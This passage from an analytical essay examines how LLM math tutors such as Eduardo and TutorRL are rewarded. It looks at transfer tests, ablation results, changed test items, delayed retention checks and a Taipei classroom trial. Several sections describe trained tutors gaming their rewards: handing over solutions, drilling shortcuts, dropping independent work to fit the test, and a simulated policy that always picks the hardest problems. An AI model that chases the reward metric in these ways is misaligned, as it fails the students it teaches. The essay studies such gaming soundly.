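If the student's solve rate rises from 0.25 to 0.55, the gain is 0.30 out of a possible 0.75, so g is 0.40. A rise from 0.70 to 0.82 also gives a g of 0.40, because it closes the same share of a smaller gap. For a fall from 0.25 to 0.15, g is −0.10.

The reward is then

R = γg if the dialogue meets both conditions and g is positive,

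R = g if it meets both and g is zero or negative,

R = −0.2 if it fails either condition.

The factor γ reduces the reward for long-winded tutoring. It is 1 as long as each message stays within 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the private reasoning before it within 512. If every message were 300 tokens long, γ would be one half, and the gain of 0.40 would give a reward of 0.20. A tutor that handed over the solution would get −0.2 however well its student did on the variant.

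### Training without the transfer test

The researchers ran an ablation, removing one part of the design at a time and retraining the smallest tutor to find out what each part contributed. The gains in the table come from 494 simulated lessons.

| Version of the 4B tutor | Gain on the variant | Gain on the same problem | Dialogues that handed over the solution | Win rate, MathDial | Win rate, Eedi |
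|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | +0.25 | +0.37 | 31% | 78% | 72% |
| Without the transfer test | +0.23 | +0.40 | 47% | 56% | 65% |
| Without the two conditions | +0.23 | +0.38 | 61% | 65% | 74% |
| Without masking | +0.24 | +0.39 | 13% | 65% | 59% |

With the transfer test removed, the tutor did slightly worse on variants and slightly better on the problem it had just taught. One would expect this from teaching to the test, but the differences of 0.02 and 0.03 are well within their margins of error of roughly 0.05 and 0.06.

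Without the transfer test, the tutor's win rates fell much further, by 22 points on MathDial and 7 on Eedi, with a sampling error of about six points. To calculate the win rates, the researchers took 500 human-led tutoring conversations from each dataset, cut each one off at the middle teacher turn, and had the tutor write the next message. A scoring model from *MathTutorBench* (2025) then compared that message with the human teacher's.

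Macina and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the student's limits. The student gains about 0.24 whether it works out the answer or copies it, so the training score can't distinguish between the two kinds of lesson. Much of that gain comes from the student's own attempts, which it can still see during the test. Even TutorRL, which gave away the solution in 83% of its dialogues here, produced a gain of 0.13 on the variants.

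The scores are similar, but the transfer test still changed the tutor, probably because training compares individual dialogues on the same problem, and averages can hide differences between those dialogues. If the tutor reveals the answer and the student writes it down, the dialogue will score well on a test that repeats the problem, but knowing that answer won't help on a variant. The tutor trained without the transfer test did give away more solutions, 47% against 31%, although it faced the same penalty for doing so.

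However, the transfer test alone did not stop the tutor from giving away solutions. When the researchers kept the test but removed the two conditions, the tutor gave the solution in 61% of dialogues, and scores on the variants barely fell. The original answer is useless on a variant, but the reward does not discourage the tutor from giving it if doing so barely lowers the score.

The win rates don't measure learning, because no student takes part in the comparison. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) reports that the scoring model was 84% accurate at telling expert teachers' replies from novices'. But the model can also rate poor tutors highly. TutorRL's untrained base model, which nearly always gave away the solution, beat the human teachers 60% of the time on MathDial, more often than the Eduardo tutor trained without the transfer test. The ablation therefore shows that the transfer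 test made the tutor's messages look more like an expert's, but it is still unknown whether students would learn more from them.

Sherpa's tutor improved a great deal on this benchmark when trained with a same-problem reward and a variety of simulated students, so a transfer test isn't the only way to get a high score.

Macina and colleagues state other limits of the ablation. They trained each version once, at one model size, and evaluated one checkpoint from each run. Two runs with identical settings would differ somewhat, and nobody has measured by how much. The version without masking is especially hard to interpret because 27% of its messages reached the student empty and 40% of its dialogues were cut short.

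All the versions also trained with a single simulated student. Adak and colleagues warn that a tutor trained against a single simulator can learn shortcuts that work only on that simulator. In *StudentSim*, the choice of simulated student changed how accurate the chess tutor was. With a different simulated student, the transfer test might have had a larger or smaller effect on Eduardo.

The largest tutor's results are some further evidence, since its untrained version was already competent. Training raised its gain on variants from 0.22 to 0.29, which is more than the margin of error, but its gain on the same problem only from 0.44 to 0.46. TutorRL's training had slightly raised the same-problem gain and left the variant gain unchanged. Together, these results suggest that a reward mostly improves performance on the test it uses. But the 14-billion-parameter tutor showed the opposite pattern,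 rising from 0.19 to 0.21 on variants and from 0.20 to 0.43 on the same problem. Its starting figures are unreliable because a quarter of the untrained model's dialogues ran out of space, so I would not rely much on either comparison.

### Which teaching moves grew and which vanished

Macina and colleagues also compared how the largest tutor taught before and after training. They used TutorMoments, a benchmark that Zhang, Ross and colleagues built by replaying moments from real tutoring sessions (*When Help is Unhelpful*). Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted each tutor's messages into 13 kinds of teaching move.

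| Move | Untrained model | Eduardo-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking for justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

In one replay, the student had to decide which of two sequences was arithmetic. Katie's added 2 each time and Tom's doubled. The untrained model explained the difference itself and told the student to check option B. Eduardo asked what the key difference was, and the student explained it.

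The two conditions account for much of the fall in explaining and supplying answers, because they penalise a tutor that does the student's work. Requests for justification grew even though the reward does not include them, and Macina and colleagues regard the move as something the tutor discovered. That may slightly overstate the discovery, since the tutor's instructions during training included the claim that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words. But the masked test also gives the tutor a strong reason to ask, because only the student's writing is kept and a student that has written out its reasoning has better notes for the test. Asking for justification is also good teaching for people, though a child who takes a test has no such transcript to read.

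These figures compare the untrained model with the full design, so they can't show how much of the change came from the transfer test alone.

Training reduced the share of messages that set the student independent work to 0.0%, even though the reward came from an unseen problem. Human tutors withdraw their help as a student improves, often by asking the student to do the next problem alone, and the benefit comes over several problems. In Eduardo's training, each episode covers one problem and ends with the test, so a turn spent on unaided work has little time to help the student.

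The tutor's failure to set independent work is the clearest sign that it fits its teaching to the test it faces, even when the test is a better one. Ai2, the institute that released TutorMoments, describes good tutoring as judging what a student needs at a given moment. A tutor that never sets independent work has stopped making that judgment. More difficult variants would probably not lead the tutor to set independent work again, because it stopped doing so due to the length of the episode rather than the content of the test.

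### Items that the drill would fail

Eduardo's variants keep the structure of the solution, so a tutor that drilled the discount rule for jackets would still earn its full reward. A pair from the dataset has the same weakness. The tutored problem gives two sides of a triangle, 5 and 2,008, and asks how many such triangles with whole-number sides have an even perimeter. The third side must be an odd number between 2,003 and 2,013, exclusive, which leaves four possibilities. The variant uses sides of 7 and 2,024, and the answer is six.

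Both answers are one less than the shorter side. This shortcut works for every problem of this kind, so a student could pass any number of variants without knowing why some lengths are impossible. If the question asked for an odd perimeter instead, the second triangle would have seven possible third sides, and the shortcut would still give six.

A stronger set of test problems could include items with a changed structure. Researchers have used such items to evaluate language models, but apparently not yet to reward a tutor. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection and had 12 doctoral students edit each one in two ways. One edit kept the original solution method, while the other made a small change that caused that method to fail.

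The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that serves as Eduardo's student. It solved 36.6% of the original problems, 31.5% of the same-method variants and 10.0% of the changed ones. When the researchers showed it the original problem with a full solution, its score rose to 36.6% on the same-method variants but only to 10.8% on the changed ones. With the solution, it solved 20 changed problems that it had failed before, but failed 18 that it had solved.

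This is discouraging for anyone who wants to reward a tutor on such items. A full worked solution gives the student more than Eduardo's tutor may say, and it made almost no difference. A conversation might do better, but the rewards would be sparse. If a good lesson doubles the student's chance on a changed problem from 2% to 4%, there is still a 52% chance that all 16 attempts fail, compared with 72% before the lesson. Many good lessons would therefore score the same as bad ones.

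Some of this difficulty is avoidable. Huang and colleagues wanted problems that required harder mathematics, but the question about an odd perimeter is no harder than the one about an even perimeter. A developer could measure the student's solve rate on each changed item before any lesson, as Macina and colleagues did for their variants, and keep the items that leave room for improvement. A student model stronger than Llama would also help.

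Writing the items takes a lot of work. Eduardo's dataset is about 31 times the size of the one that took 12 doctoral students to produce. A language model could draft changed items, but having it solve them again would confirm only the answers, and the developer would also need to know that the drilled method fails on them. The developer could have a model apply the suspected shortcut to each new item and discard the item if the result is correct, but this would catch only the shortcuts someone had thought of.

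### Items that tempt the student

A changed problem is more informative if misusing the old method gives a recognisable wrong answer, as when the drilled student gives $75 for the jacket whose price rose. In an example from Huang and colleagues, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three sit next to one another is 1/12. In the changed problem, the three present in order, and the first must sit beside the second and the second beside the third. The second presenter must now sit in the middle, so the chance is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, got this right in half of 20 trials, and some of its mistakes came from treating the problem as the old one and answering 1/12.

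A developer could penalize the tutor whenever the student gives the tempting answer. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a weak student might not give that answer often enough for the penalty to matter. Of Llama's 251 errors on the changed problems, only 18 matched the answer to the original. This undercounts misuse of the old method, since applying it to new numbers can produce a new wrong answer, but Huang and colleagues found that weaker models more often failed through ordinary slips and gaps in knowledge.

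Tempting items could also reward the tutor for making students distrust the old method, if that method always fails on the test. The test must therefore include ordinary variants on which the method works, so that the student has to decide when to use it.

### Several items after each dialogue

Researchers have tried only one part of this design as a reward, the use of several items. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) rewarded their note-writing coach this way in *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning*. In mathematics, however, every set of notes in a training step was tested on the same eight problems, which could not match every set. A tutor's items should share a method with the lesson, or at least a principle.

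For the jacket lesson, a test with one discount problem and one price-rise problem would give half marks to the drilled student and full marks to the student who understood. The discount problem would also provide some signal early in training, when every student fails the price-rise problem.

Testing the student on several items would also reduce noise. If a lesson raises the student's true solve rate from 0.25 to 0.55, 16 attempts will produce between 7 and 11 correct answers about four times in five, so the measured gain could easily be 0.25 or 0.58 instead of 0.40. More attempts at the same item would reduce this variation, but not the variation that comes from which item the student happens to get.

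Suppose equally good lessons have an average solve rate of one half, but their solve rates on any one item typically differ from that average by 0.2 because some lessons suit the item better than others. With 16 attempts at one item, the typical error in a lesson's score is about 0.23. With four attempts at each of four items, it is about 0.15. Both methods use 16 attempts by the student model, but the second requires someone to write and check four times as many items.

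### Fresh items

Using new test items for every lesson would prevent a tutor from learning the questions on a particular test. Programs that generate such items already exist for evaluation. The one in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) changes a statement in a logic puzzle so that the same principle leads to a different, unique solution. *PEBBLE*, a benchmark for AI tutors, produces items from templates so that models are less likely to have seen them.

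Fresh items alone would do little for Eduardo. A typical training run has 100 steps with 16 problems each. These 1,600 problems come from a pool several times as large, so the tutor already rarely sees the same pair twice. It can still learn to drill, because every pair follows the same pattern. Fresh items would matter more with a small set written by experts. With 279 problems, each would come up nearly six times in a run of that length, with 16 dialogues each time.

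A generator would have to vary more than names and numbers to detect drilling. For example, it could vary whether a price rose or fell and whether the question asks for the old price, the new price or the rate.

### What the tutor should know about the test

A tutor teaching discounts cannot know that the test will cover price rises, so the test may seem unfair. This matters less than it would for a schoolteacher, because every dialogue in a group is scored on the same items. But if the items range too widely, differences in reward within a group will depend on which side topics the tutor happened to mention. Over many lessons, the tutor might learn to mention as many as possible.

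Eduardo's instructions describe the test only as "a similar problem" that the student should be able to solve afterwards. A developer could instead describe the domain, such as finding an original value after any percentage change, while keeping the items hidden. This follows Popham's advice on high-stakes school tests. The tutor might then drill one rule for discounts and another for rises, so the test would need items that no short list of rules covers, such as a discount followed by a rise.

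Researchers could use such items to audit tutors before anyone retrains a tutor on them. Macina and colleagues have released their tutors, training environment and data, and the problems from Huang and colleagues come in matched sets. A researcher could have Eduardo teach each original problem and then test the student on the original, the same-method variant and the changed one. Repeating this with the version trained without the transfer test would show whether rewarding near transfer produces any far transfer.

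## Delayed retention checks as a reward

Eduardo's student took its test as soon as the dialogue ended. Even with better problems, a test given then could not show whether students retain what they learn. A developer could instead base the tutor's reward on a delayed retention check. Several researchers have called for longer-term rewards, but nobody appears to have trained a language-model tutor on a real delayed score.

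### How waiting can reverse the ranking

In an invented example, tutor A's students score 0.80 straight after the lesson and lose half of what they have left every four days. Tutor B's students start at 0.70 and lose half every 14 days. After t days, their average scores are

A: 0.80 × 2^(−t/4)

B: 0.70 × 2^(−t/14)

| Days after the lesson | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor A's students | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
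| Tutor B's students | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

Tutor A would earn the higher reward if students were tested immediately, but tutor B would if they were tested a week later. Real students showed similar reversals in the experiments on blocked and mixed practice.

The length of the delay matters too. The two groups have equal scores after about 26 hours, so a test the next day would hardly show a difference between the tutors. The gap is widest after about 11 days, at 29 points. By eight weeks it has shrunk to four points, because both groups have forgotten nearly everything. A developer would have to choose the delay without knowing these curves.

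### Rewards that look one reply ahead

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, worked with a much shorter horizon. They gave each possible tutor message the score

λy + (1 − λ)r,

where y is the predicted chance that the student's next reply will be correct, r is GPT-4o's rating of the message as teaching, and λ is normally one half. They then trained a small model to prefer the messages that scored higher. The predicted chance of a correct reply rose from 0.47 to 0.65.

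The trained tutor did this mainly by setting more manageable tasks. In one dialogue, a student calculates the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked the student to recalculate the total. The trained tutor asked only for $50 divided by 2. The predicted chance of a correct reply was 0.59 for GPT-4o's message and 0.84 for the trained tutor's. Small steps can be good teaching, but a student can divide 50 by 2 without learning how to set up the problem.

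Scarlatos and colleagues name longer-term outcomes, such as mastery of a concept or results on a post-dialogue test, as future work. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues go further and call a delayed test of transfer the real measure of learning. *StudentSim* calls for simulated students that acquire, retain and forget knowledge over many sessions, since its own capture only a single update after guidance. According to Adak and colleagues, frequent rewards during a dialogue are easy to learn from but also easy to game, while delayed outcomes are closer to student learning but noisy, and they depend on the simulator if the students are simulated.

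### Making a frozen student forget

A simulated student with frozen weights will give the same range of answers if it is shown the same transcript a month later. A developer who wants to include a delay therefore has to simulate its effect on memory, and the tutor will learn to teach in ways that score well under that simulated effect.

Deleting the whole dialogue goes too far, because it returns the student to its starting state and every tutor then earns a gain of zero. A developer could keep a summary instead, but the tutor would then learn to teach whatever gets into the summary. If summaries tend to keep formulas and drop the reasons for them, training will favour a tutor that drills formulas. Hiding the tutor's words, as Macina and colleagues did, similarly favours whatever the tutor can get the student to write down.

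Some simulators have a more elaborate memory. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, describes one that records observations as facts, then moves them into short- or long-term memory when something reinforces them. A tutor trained on such a simulator might learn to repeat each point just often enough to get it stored.

Designers could also insert other lessons between the teaching and the test. The student would then have to work out which lesson applies, which is useful to test. But the original lesson is still in the text, and a model that handles long texts well may find it there. The tutor could make it easier to find by giving each method a distinctive name, which might not help a child much.

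A developer can also have an equation do the forgetting. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction*, come closest to training a language-model tutor this way. Their simulated student has a mastery level between 0 and 1 for each concept. If the tutor leaves a concept alone for Δt steps, its mastery m falls to

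m × e^(−Δt/S),

where S is the student's memory stability. With S at 10, a mastery of 0.70 falls to 0.42 after five steps. Jiang and colleagues designed this to make the tutor return to earlier concepts at intervals. The steps are part of the dialogue, however, so the tutor learns to space its teaching over a conversation rather than over weeks. The reward combines judged teaching quality with gains in mastery and signs of deeper thinking in the student's replies. It does not include a delayed test.

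A more basic problem with this kind of equation is that S is fixed for each student however the tutor teaches, so a drilled rule fades as fast as an idea the student understood. In the example of tutors A and B, a shared half-life of seven days would leave their students at 0.40 and 0.35 after a week, with tutor A still ahead. A delay can reverse the ranking only if the rate of forgetting depends on the teaching. The developer would have to write that dependence into the simulator, for instance by doubling the half-life whenever the student explains a step. The tutor would then learn to ask for explanations only because the developer already believed they slow forgetting, and rewarding explanations directly would have much the same effect.

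Jiang and colleagues checked whether their simulator was realistic by asking four education experts to choose the most authentic of three replies in 100 cases. The experts picked the simulator's reply 41.7% of the time and a real student's 42.1%. This is good evidence that the simulator sounds like a student, but the test didn't measure whether it forgets material the way a student does.

Real records of forgetting offer a better basis. Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, used 23 million learning records from 33,700 users of a language-learning platform. Their system chooses which item to study next and does not hold conversations. It predicts the chance of recalling an item as 2^(−Δt/h), where Δt is the time since the last review and h is the item's half-life. The reward for a review combines the predicted chance that the learner had forgotten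 the item with a weighted bonus for any increase in its half-life.

Suppose a word has a half-life of four days and the learner reviews it after four days, which raises the half-life to seven. The first part of the reward is 0.5, and the second is the weight times 3. This system can get more reward by making memories last, which Jiang and colleagues' tutor cannot. But its reward still depends on predicted memory rather than a later test. The formula also assumes perfect recall straight after study. That assumption is tolerable for vocabulary, but it would hide most of what matters in a lesson on percentages, which students can finish without having understood it.

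Forgetting curves are probably safer as a guide to teaching than as a reward. *Teaching According to Students' Aptitude* (2025) describes a mathematics tutor that uses one to estimate what a student has forgotten and adapts its teaching to match. An error in the curve makes the tutor review a topic too early or too late, but if the same curve is used in a reward, training will push the tutor to exploit the error.

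Language models can forget in a more literal sense if their weights keep changing. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning can lose the ability to solve problems they had mastered as training moves on to others. The longer the researchers waited before reintroducing those problems, from 5 training steps up to 40, the further the model fell behind one that had reviewed them immediately. According to *FOREVER* (2026), recent studies have found that models forget quickly at first and then more slowly, much as people do.

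A developer could therefore train a copy of the student on each lesson, train it further on other material and then test it. This would be expensive, because a training run like Eduardo's, with 1,600 problems and 16 dialogues on each, would need 25,600 separately trained students. The delay would also be measured in training steps, and nobody knows how many correspond to a week in a child's life. Even if the student's forgetting curve resembled a person's, the student might not forget the same lessons. The tutor might then learn to give lessons that survive the later training but that people would forget.

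### Waiting for real students

Developers do not need an equation to model forgetting when the students are real, but they have to wait longer for the reward. If the developer waited a week for results before each of the 100 updates in the same training run, the run would take nearly two years.

The model behind a tutoring product may change several times in that period. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for trials of educational AI in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, where a sound result may apply to a version that schools no longer use. A developer could avoid the repeated waiting by collecting all the delayed results first and training on them together, much as Scarlatos and colleagues trained on a fixed set of scored messages. But those results would come from the old tutor's lessons, so they would become a less reliable guide to what the tutor's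 new lessons achieve as training changed its behaviour.

Human students also can't be reset to the same state after a dialogue. TutorRL's training compared eight dialogues between the tutor and identical copies of one student. With people, each dialogue needs a different student, so differences in ability, sleep and interest also affect the comparison.

The resulting noise is large. Suppose each student answers one question, and one tutor's students have a 55% chance of getting it right while another's have 50%. If the developer compares one student from each group, the better tutor comes out ahead 27.5% of the time and the worse one 22.5%. The rest are ties. The number of students needed in each group to detect the difference reliably is about

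n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The 0.25 is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer when about half the answers are correct, and the 0.05 is the difference to be detected. If 30% of students never take the delayed test, each group must start with 1,570 / 0.7, or about 2,240 students.

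Losing 30% of students before a delayed test is realistic. Harrison and colleagues ran a trial of Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with English secondary-school students revising science. Of the 929 students who took the first test, 644 took the second four weeks later, a loss of 31%. The trial still found a benefit of 0.33 standard deviations, but more of the comparison group (33%) than of the Medly group (28%) missed the second test, which may have biased the result.

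Longer tests would reduce the number of students needed. With ten questions per student, and a correlation of 0.2 between one student's answers to different questions, each group would need about 440 students, or 630 to allow for the same losses. Reinforcement learning also doesn't need every comparison to be reliable, since small signals add up over many updates. But a developer would still need thousands of students to come back.

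Missing students can distort the reward as well as weaken it. Suppose 50 of 100 students would pass the delayed test and 30 of the others don't return. The pass rate among those who take it is 50 out of 70, or 71%, although nobody has learned more. A tutor rewarded on that figure could benefit from discouraging weak students from returning. Counting absentees as failures would prevent this, but it would reward the tutor for attendance, which accounted for about two thirds of the gain on the prize formula in Kenya. That might be less of a problem here, since keeping students coming back is useful. Zhai and colleagues account for dropout in training by multiplying future rewards by the estimated chance that the learner will continue.

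### Short-term measures as stand-ins

A compromise is to run one study with real students, find a short-term measure that predicts their delayed scores, and train the tutor to improve it. The measure might be whether students can explain a step in their own words. The developer can then reward the tutor immediately and has to wait for delayed scores only once.

The measure has to predict differences in retention between tutors as well as between students. Able students tend to do well on both immediate and delayed tests whoever teaches them, so the two scores could be closely related within each tutor's class. A developer who relied on that relationship would still choose tutor A, the wrong one. The study therefore has to assign students at random to a range of tutors and check whether the measure predicts which tutors' students remember more. With ten tutors and the ten-question test above,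 that would take about 6,300 students.

A measure that passes this check can still stop predicting retention once a tutor is trained on it, an example of Goodhart's law. Suppose 40% of students can explain the key step after an ordinary lesson. A week later, 70% of these students pass a test, compared with 30% of the rest, so the overall pass rate is 46%. Training then raises the share who can explain the step to 90%, but the tutor does this by teaching students a stock sentence to repeat. The developer predicts a pass rate of 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30, or 66%. The actual rate stays at 46%, because the students who can explain the step only by repeating the sentence still pass at a rate of 30%.

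The developer could discover this only by testing the trained tutor's real students after a delay. These tests could be occasional, because they would be used to check the stand-in rather than to reward every dialogue.

### A practice sequence judged by a final exam

One large trial shows what this approach can achieve, although its system chose practice problems rather than what the tutor said. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All the students had the same video lessons and GPT-4o chatbot, which was instructed not to give direct answers. The researchers randomly assigned each student either a fixed sequence of problems, ordered from easy to hard within each module, or a sequence chosen by an algorithm.

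The course ended with a written exam in school, without digital devices. The researchers analysed 770 of the 1,047 participating students, excluding those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or followed a programme that wasn't comparable. Students with the personalised sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.28), enough to move an average student to the 56th percentile. Beginners gained about 0.22 standard deviations, while students with Python experience gained almost nothing.

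Chung and colleagues equate the overall gain with six to nine months of schooling. Chung has since called the conversion "not a perfect estimate", according to the Star-Telegram. The students were volunteers, The Hechinger Report notes, so the effect might differ in compulsory classes.

The exam score was never part of the reward. The algorithm earned its reward for choosing problems of a suitable difficulty:

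reward = 1 − 0.25 × |chosen level − suitable level|,

with levels from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). To find the suitable level, it estimated how far a student still was from their best performance in the module. This gap starts at 1. An easy problem is suitable while the gap is above 0.6, a medium one down to 0.4, a hard one down to 0.2 and a very hard one after that. Solving a problem at level a multiplies the gap by e^(−τ(1.2 + a)), where τ is the student's learning speed. With τ at 0.3, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.70, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.10 if the algorithm sets two easy problems, a medium one and a hard one. Very hard problems are suitable from then on.

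The algorithm could not observe this gap, so it inferred it from the number of meaningful attempts students needed. A language model counted these attempts, ignoring resubmissions that only fixed typos or formatting. The counts were a modest predictor of learning outcomes, explaining 14% of the variation, compared with 8% for counts of all submissions.

The reward was also easy to exploit. In a simulation by Chung and colleagues, a neural network trained on it with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to choose the hardest level every time. The likely reason is in the formulas. For the student above, a very hard first problem earns only 0.25, but it cuts the gap to 0.28. The second earns 0.75, and every later one earns the full 1. Over 15 problems, this strategy averages 0.93. The researchers had to add an extra penalty for difficult problems at the start. Real students never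 used this version. Their problems were chosen by an algorithm that simulated possible sequences before each choice, and the course required some medium, hard and very hard problems in every module.

The reward did not account for memory. In the algorithm's model of a student, the gap can only shrink, so the modelled student never forgets. The personalised sequence may have helped mainly by keeping students working. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the researchers attribute almost all of the exam gain to more time and more attempts. They caution that this relationship may not be causal, because they did not assign effort at random.

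The exam was only partly a delayed retention check. Students had first studied the earliest topics months before, but later modules built on those topics, and the exam came at the end of the course rather than after a break. It did test the stand-in against unaided work that had no influence on the reward. But the trial compared only one trained sequence with one fixed sequence, so it can't show whether training harder on the same reward would have raised exam scores further or produced more of the behaviour seen in the simulation.
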